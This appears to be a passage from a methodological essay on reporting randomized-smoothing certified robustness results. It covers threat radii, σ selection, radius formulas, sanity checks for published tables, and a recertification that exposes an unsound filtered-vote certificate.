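1. State the threat radius, meaning the largest perturbation the system has to withstand, and explain where it comes from. If the threat is an L∞ limit of ε on d coordinates, the L2 radius has to be at least ε√d. Li makes this conversion for network traffic. With ε = 0.05 the required radius is about 0.19 to 0.26, depending on how many features the attacker controls, and Li acknowledges that the reported radii of 0.05 and 0.15 do not fully cover it. On CIFAR-10, the common L∞ limit of 8/255 requires an L2 radius of 1.74.

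2. Choose σ on validation images, using the sample budget of the final run, and print the rule. The natural rule is to take the σ with the highest certified accuracy at the threat radius. Other settings need the same treatment. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, compared nine thresholds for discarding noisy copies on which the network is unsure. Their development images favoured discarding none, and they confirmed this choice on images they had not used before.

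3. State N, α, the number of copies in the first vote, the formula for the radius and which test images the run covers. Say also whether an image with a radius of exactly r counts as certified at r. This matters at the cap, where many images can share the same radius.

4. Print one row for each σ, starting at r = 0, with the constant classifier as a further row. Put a dash instead of 0.0 wherever the radius is beyond the cap.

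5. Give a margin of error for the choice of test images and, separately, the standard deviation over several training runs. When two methods share the test images, add the number of images that only one of them certifies at the threat radius, since a paired comparison needs these counts.

6. Release the vote counts for every image.

A useful per-image results file lists each image's index, its true label, the class that won the first vote, and the number of final copies that went to each class. For CIFAR-10, the file holds about 100,000 whole numbers per noise level and takes up less than a megabyte. Anyone can use it to recompute the curve, the average certified radius (ACR), the median and the p_A distribution, switch to a stricter α or another formula, and compare the network with a later one image by image. Without counts for every class, the p_A distribution would be incomplete below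 0.5.

Khilji and colleagues improved their certified results by reusing saved counts. They had certified a filtered classifier on the 2,000 images of CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set in the style of CIFAR-10, and later applied a sharper formula to the same counts without running the network again. The number of correctly certified images rose from 829 to 892 at r = 0.2, and from 0 to 381 at r = 0.5.

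### What must match before two tables can be compared

Both papers need the same N and α. Most papers use α = 0.001, but *RRISE* sets α = 0.25 for its sampling baselines in the main comparison, so each lower bound on p_A has up to a one in four chance of being wrong. At N = 10,000, the larger α raises the radius cap from 3.20σ to 3.64σ. The increase is smaller for inputs with lower agreement, such as from about 1.23σ to 1.27σ at 90 per cent.

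The 25 per cent also means something different in the certificates that *RRISE* itself produces. CERTIFY's failure probability applies to each input separately and comes only from the random noise, so a fresh run on the same input would probably correct a bad bound. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the class probabilities from the clean image, then subtracts a fixed margin that it sets with calibration images. Its guarantee is for a randomly drawn test image, so up to a quarter of the images may get a bound that is too high. Rerunning the calculation does not correct these bounds, because the second network gives the same answer each time. The affected images may also have something in common. Certified accuracies from *RRISE* and CERTIFY therefore mean different things even at the same nominal α.

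The formula for the radius also has to match. The two-class formula can certify inputs that the one-class formula cannot, but its upper bound on p_B has to hold for whichever class is the runner-up. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* therefore divides α by the number of classes, and gives a counterexample to dividing it by two. With a thousand classes, each bound gets a failure probability of one in a million. For the earlier input with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.10, this lowers the radius from 0.58σ to about 0.56σ at N = 100,000, and by more with fewer copies. To reduce this loss, the paper uses the first vote to sort the classes into a few groups, and divides α by the number of groups.

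*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* follows Cohen and colleagues' procedure but computes the radius as

R = σ√(−2 ln(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²)).

If all the other votes go to one class, this gives 1.01σ at p_A = 0.9, where Cohen and colleagues' formula gives 1.28σ. At p_A = 0.99 the two radii are 1.80σ and 2.33σ. The same votes give radii more than a fifth smaller, and a reader comparing the two papers' accuracies would wrongly attribute the difference to the network.

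Extra training data and larger models can also affect the scores more than the method under study does. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues used a network of about 26 million parameters, while *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) combines a 552-million-parameter denoiser with an 87-million-parameter classifier. Comparing two rows of a table gives little evidence about the training objective unless both use the same architecture and data.

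Even N does not fully measure computation. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) compares systems that denoise and classify each noisy copy once with systems that denoise it five times and take a majority vote. Voting raised certified accuracy for two of the methods but required five times as many denoising runs for the same N.

### The object that the radius protects

A certified radius applies to the vector that receives the noise. For images this is nearly always the pixel values, but audio systems offer several choices. In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) added noise either to the waveform or to the log-mel features, which record the energy in each frequency band on a logarithmic scale. On ESC-50, a set of environmental sounds, feature smoothing at σ = 0.02 certified 68.42 per cent of the clips with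 some positive radius, while waveform smoothing certified 65.53 per cent.

These two percentages don't show that features are the more robust choice. An attacker who plays a sound near the microphone changes the waveform, but the feature certificate is for changes to the features. There is no fixed conversion between the two, because computing features from a waveform is nonlinear and discards information. The same σ = 0.02 also means a different amount of noise in each case, because the units differ. The gap between the percentages is smaller than the ±2.95 points that Park and colleagues report for the waveform result. On spoken keywords the order reverses, with 91.59 per cent for features and 92.10 per cent for waveforms.

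Radii in the same kind of space can still differ in meaning. At σ = 0.0025, the median waveform radius is 0.007996 for both keywords and environmental sounds. Relative to the loudness of the clip, the radius is 83.98 decibels below the signal for keywords and 90.97 decibels below it for environmental sounds, so the guarantee for environmental sounds is weaker. Park and colleagues attribute the gap to different waveform energies. The difference in clip length accounts for exactly 6.99 decibels, because the environmental clips last five seconds, the keyword clips last one, and all of them have the same average power. The medians are equal because both are 3.20σ, the largest radius that 10,000 noisy copies can certify. The medians at the three other noise levels are also at this cap.

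Processing after the noise is added also affects the results. When Park and colleagues clipped the noisy waveform to the range from −1 to 1, the share of keywords with a positive radius fell from 92.25 to 80.05 per cent. The certificate is still valid, but for a classifier that includes the clipping. Their decibel figures imply that the waveforms have a root-mean-square value of 1, so clipping also cuts off many peaks of the clean recording, and much of the fall probably has little to do with noise.

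They recommend that every audio paper state what the certificate covers, where the noise enters, how the system sets the volume, and what happens to the signal afterwards. An image paper can do the same in one sentence by stating the pixel range and whether the code adds noise before standardising the colours.

### A model table

The table below applies the procedure to Gaussian training and MACER, using CIFAR-10 accuracies (in per cent) from Sun and colleagues. The threat radius of 0.5 is only illustrative. Every row uses N = 100,000, α = 0.001, the one-class formula and one trained network.

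| σ | Classifier | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian training | 81.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 32.4 | – | – | – |
| 0.25 | MACER | 78.7 | 68.3 | 55.9 | 40.8 | – | – | – |
| 0.25 | Constant | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | – | – | – |
| 0.5 | Gaussian training | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 34.0 | 23.7 | 9.4 | – |
| 0.5 | MACER | 64.7 | 57.4 | 49.5 | 42.1 | 34.0 | 19.2 | – |
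| 0.5 | Constant | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | – |
| 1.0 | Gaussian training | 51.5 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 29.4 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 6.0 |
| 1.0 | MACER | 39.5 | 36.9 | 34.6 | 31.7 | 28.9 | 23.8 | 18.6 |
| 1.0 | Constant | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

There are no published validation results for choosing σ here. At r = 0.5, σ = 0.25 has the highest test accuracy for both methods, by 4.3 and 6.4 points over the next best σ, so validation images would almost certainly have led to the same choice.

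These are MACER's leads over Gaussian training at σ = 0.25, with 95 per cent margins calculated as if the two scores were independent. The margins are probably too wide, because both networks classified the same 10,000 images.

| Radius | MACER's lead (points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | −2.6 ± 1.1 |
| 0.25 | +1.6 ± 1.3 |
| 0.5 | +5.9 ± 1.4 |
| 0.75 | +8.4 ± 1.3 |

The margins don't include variation between training runs. If each method's results varied with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, which is within the range Sun and colleagues measured for their own method, the margin at r = 0.25 would grow to about ±1.7 and the lead would no longer be clear. The lead at the threat radius would still be much larger than its margin.

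The table supports this claim: "On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, the MACER network certifies 55.9 per cent of the test images at an L2 radius of 0.5, against 50.0 per cent for Gaussian training, but is 2.6 percentage points less accurate at r = 0."

The table does not support "MACER is more robust than Gaussian training", because which method scores higher depends on the radius at every noise level. It also does not support "MACER classifies 78.7 per cent of images correctly and certifies 34.0 per cent at radius 1.0", because those two numbers in the table belong to different networks.

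### Warning signs and their tests

A reader can check most published tables with a calculator. The examples use Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results unless they say otherwise.

| Warning sign | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A single ACR | Divide ACR by accuracy at r = 0, then by the cap. A result near 1 means that almost every correct answer sits at the cap, as with a constant classifier. | At σ = 0.5: 0.43 for Gaussian training, 0.55 for MACER, 1 for the constant classifier |
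| No accuracy at r = 0 | Divide ACR by the cap to get the lowest accuracy that could have produced it. If that is far below a useful level, the missing number matters. | The biased method's ACR of 0.844 at σ = 1.0 guarantees only 22 per cent. The actual figure is 42.0. |
| Zeros at large radii | Divide r by σ and compare with Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)). Above that value, every classifier scores zero. | With N = 10,000 and α = 0.001, the limit is 3.20 |
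| A row without σ | Divide the largest radius with a non-zero entry by 3.81 (at the usual settings) to get the smallest σ that could certify it. Ask whether a network with that much noise could reach the accuracy at r = 0. | A CAT-RS row with 76.3 at r = 0 and 14.2 at r = 2.5 needs σ of at least 0.66, but CAT-RS reaches only 62.3 at σ = 0.5. The row mixes networks. |
| A small gain | Multiply the gain by the number of test images. A net lead of fewer than six images can't be significant at the 5 per cent level. For larger leads, use the paired margin. | On 500 images, a gain of 1.0 point is five images |

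When a table contains both an ACR and a curve, each can be used to check the other. Let a_k be the certified accuracy, as a fraction, at the printed radius r_k. Since the curve never rises,

Σ a_(k+1) (r_(k+1) − r_k) ≤ ACR ≤ Σ a_k (r_(k+1) − r_k),

where the last interval runs to the cap and adds nothing to the lower limit. An ACR outside these limits cannot come from the same run as the curve.

The abbreviation ACR also needs checking, because in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* it stands for absolute certified accuracy, which is a percentage, not a distance. The same paper reports a conditional accuracy that counts only the predictions with a certificate. This is close to 100 per cent for all its methods, including the one whose absolute accuracy drops to 2 per cent, so a conditional score has to appear beside the share of inputs it covers.

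### The tests applied to a published table

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* lists ACR beside certified accuracy at ten radii for each σ. Its MNIST table compares several earlier methods, whose results appear to come from runs with different settings.

At the middle noise level, σ = 0.5, plain smoothing certifies 23.8 per cent of the digits at r = 1.5 and SmoothAdv certifies 26.2 per cent. Both score 0.0 at r = 1.75, while MACER and Consistency still certify 50.0 and 60.5 per cent. The largest radius that can be certified at this noise level is 1.91 with 100,000 copies and 1.60 with 10,000. The simplest explanation is that plain smoothing and SmoothAdv were run with 10,000 copies and the other two with 100,000. If so, the zeros result from the smaller sample budget, and the table doesn't show how the methods compare at r = 1.75.

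The last digits are further evidence of this. All 42 non-zero accuracies for plain smoothing and SmoothAdv are multiples of 0.2%, as they would be with 500 test images. MACER's are whole percentages, presumably rounded in an earlier paper. Some of Consistency's have odd last digits, which 500 images cannot produce.

The ACR of 1.094 for plain smoothing at the highest noise level (σ = 1.0) also fails the area test. The printed accuracies fall from 77.0 per cent at r = 0 to 3.2 per cent at r = 2.25. The area under the curve can therefore be at most 0.927 up to r = 2.25 and 0.050 from there to the cap of 3.81, or 0.98 in total. For the ACR to be 1.094, the last 3.2 per cent of the digits would need an average radius of about 7.5. This ACR matters because it puts plain smoothing above SmoothAdv (1.081), although SmoothAdv certifies more digits at every printed radius up to 1.75.

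### Recertifying a released model

None of these tests can detect a radius formula that is wrong for the system it is applied to. Detecting such an error requires rerunning the model or reading the code. Khilji and colleagues did both for the image version of AuditVotes, a certified defence by Lai and colleagues (2026) that discards noisy copies on which the network's confidence is 0.9 or lower and takes the vote among the rest.

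The released code divides the winning votes by the number of copies that survive the filter, then uses a lower bound on this share as p_A in σΦ⁻¹(p_A). But Cohen and colleagues' proof uses the winning class's share of all noisy copies. If the filter discards 90 per cent of the copies and the winning class receives 90 per cent of the survivors, the code starts from 0.9, although only 9 per cent of all copies both survived the filter and were assigned to that class. Moving the input also changes how many copies survive, which the proof does not allow for.

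Khilji and colleagues give an example on the number line with σ = 1. The filter keeps only noisy copies that land below −1, which count as one class, or above 1, which count as the other. For an input at −0.1, the left class gets 57.6 per cent of the surviving votes, and the formula gives a radius of 0.19. But by symmetry the classes tie at 0, so the true distance to the boundary is 0.1. Their corrected certificate keeps the discarded copies in the denominator and uses the two-class formula, which here gives exactly 0.1.

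They then certified the released network on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with σ = 0.25, N = 10,000 and α = 0.001. Each calculation used the same noisy copies. The middle columns show the percentage of images that the classifier gets right with a radius above the stated value.

| Calculation | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released formula (unsound) | 68.35 | 60.07 | 44.06 | 0.667 |
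| Corrected, same filter | 51.53 | 32.02 | 13.94 | 0.333 |
| Without the filter | 55.25 | 39.17 | 24.03 | 0.392 |

With a valid formula, the filter lowers certified accuracy at r = 0.5 by 7 points, but the invalid formula makes it appear to add 21. This 28-point error is larger than any difference between training methods at this noise level in Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 table.

A radius can be correct even if its proof is invalid, so Khilji and colleagues searched for label changes inside the claimed radii on 128 images, selected without looking at the network's output. They found and independently confirmed twelve label changes. Twelve is a minimum for those 128 images, and they do not present it as a rate for the whole test set.

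The run took 7,562 seconds, just over two hours, on one consumer graphics card. When a run is this short, there is little reason to certify only 500 CIFAR-10 images. The run was not an exact reproduction, because the released code does not fix the random seed for the noise. The researchers kept their own records for all 10,000 images so that others can repeat the scoring.

They also certified CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,021 newly collected images meant to resemble CIFAR-10. Without the filter, certified accuracy at r = 0.5 fell from 39.17 per cent on CIFAR-10 to 23.95 per cent on CIFAR-10.1, a drop of about 15 points from a small change in how the images were collected. The margin of error on the original test set, about one point, covers only images drawn in the same way.

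### Reporting since the critique

Sun and colleagues published their critique as a preprint in October 2024 and at a conference in mid-2025. Smoothing papers since then have not followed a common format for reporting results. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), which aims to reduce the computation needed for sampling, plots a certified accuracy curve for each noise level, much as Cohen and colleagues did. The table below lists it with ten others, from July 2025 to September 2026, and gives the main scores in each.

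| Paper | Date | How it reports robustness |
|---|---|---|
| *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* | July 2025 | Certified accuracy for each σ |
| *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* | Sept 2025 | ACR beside certified accuracy for each σ |
| *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* | Sept 2025 | Certified error at fixed radii, with its own radius formula |
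| Seferis and colleagues | Sept 2025 | Loss of ACR and certified accuracy as N falls, derived from the p_A distribution |
| Sun and colleagues (*Dual Randomized Smoothing*) | Dec 2025 | Certified accuracy for single σ and for the whole system, plus distributions of radius differences |
| *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* | Apr 2026 | Certified accuracy curves for each σ |
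| *RRISE* | June 2026 | Certified accuracy at r = 0 and two radius distributions |
| Park and colleagues | June 2026 | Share of correct clips with a positive radius, median radius |
| Li | July 2026 | Certified accuracy at fixed radii, median radius |
| *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* | July 2026 | Certified accuracy curves, with σ chosen by area |
| Khilji and colleagues | Sept 2026 | Certified accuracy curves, median radius, counts for each image |

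Certified accuracy in some form is by far the most common score. One paper reports ACR as a column, another studies it, and the regression paper uses it, as the area under the curve, in its rule for choosing σ.

*RRISE* comes close to the proposal to publish distributions, but its two versions have different denominators. The first gives the share of all test images that have a p_A bound between 0.5 and 0.75 and a radius above t. The second gives the share of images with a certificate that have a radius above t. A method that certified only 100 of 10,000 images, all at the cap, would look perfect in the second version. Neither version requires the prediction to be correct, so both need certified accuracy reported beside them.

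*Dual Randomized Smoothing* cites the critique, but both come from the same group. *RRISE*, Park and colleagues, and Khilji and colleagues do not cite it. Eleven papers are a small, unsystematic sample, and several concern audio, network traffic or regression, where researchers never competed over CIFAR-10 averages. The papers show that ACR was still in use in September 2025, but not how common it is or whether the critique has changed anyone's practice.
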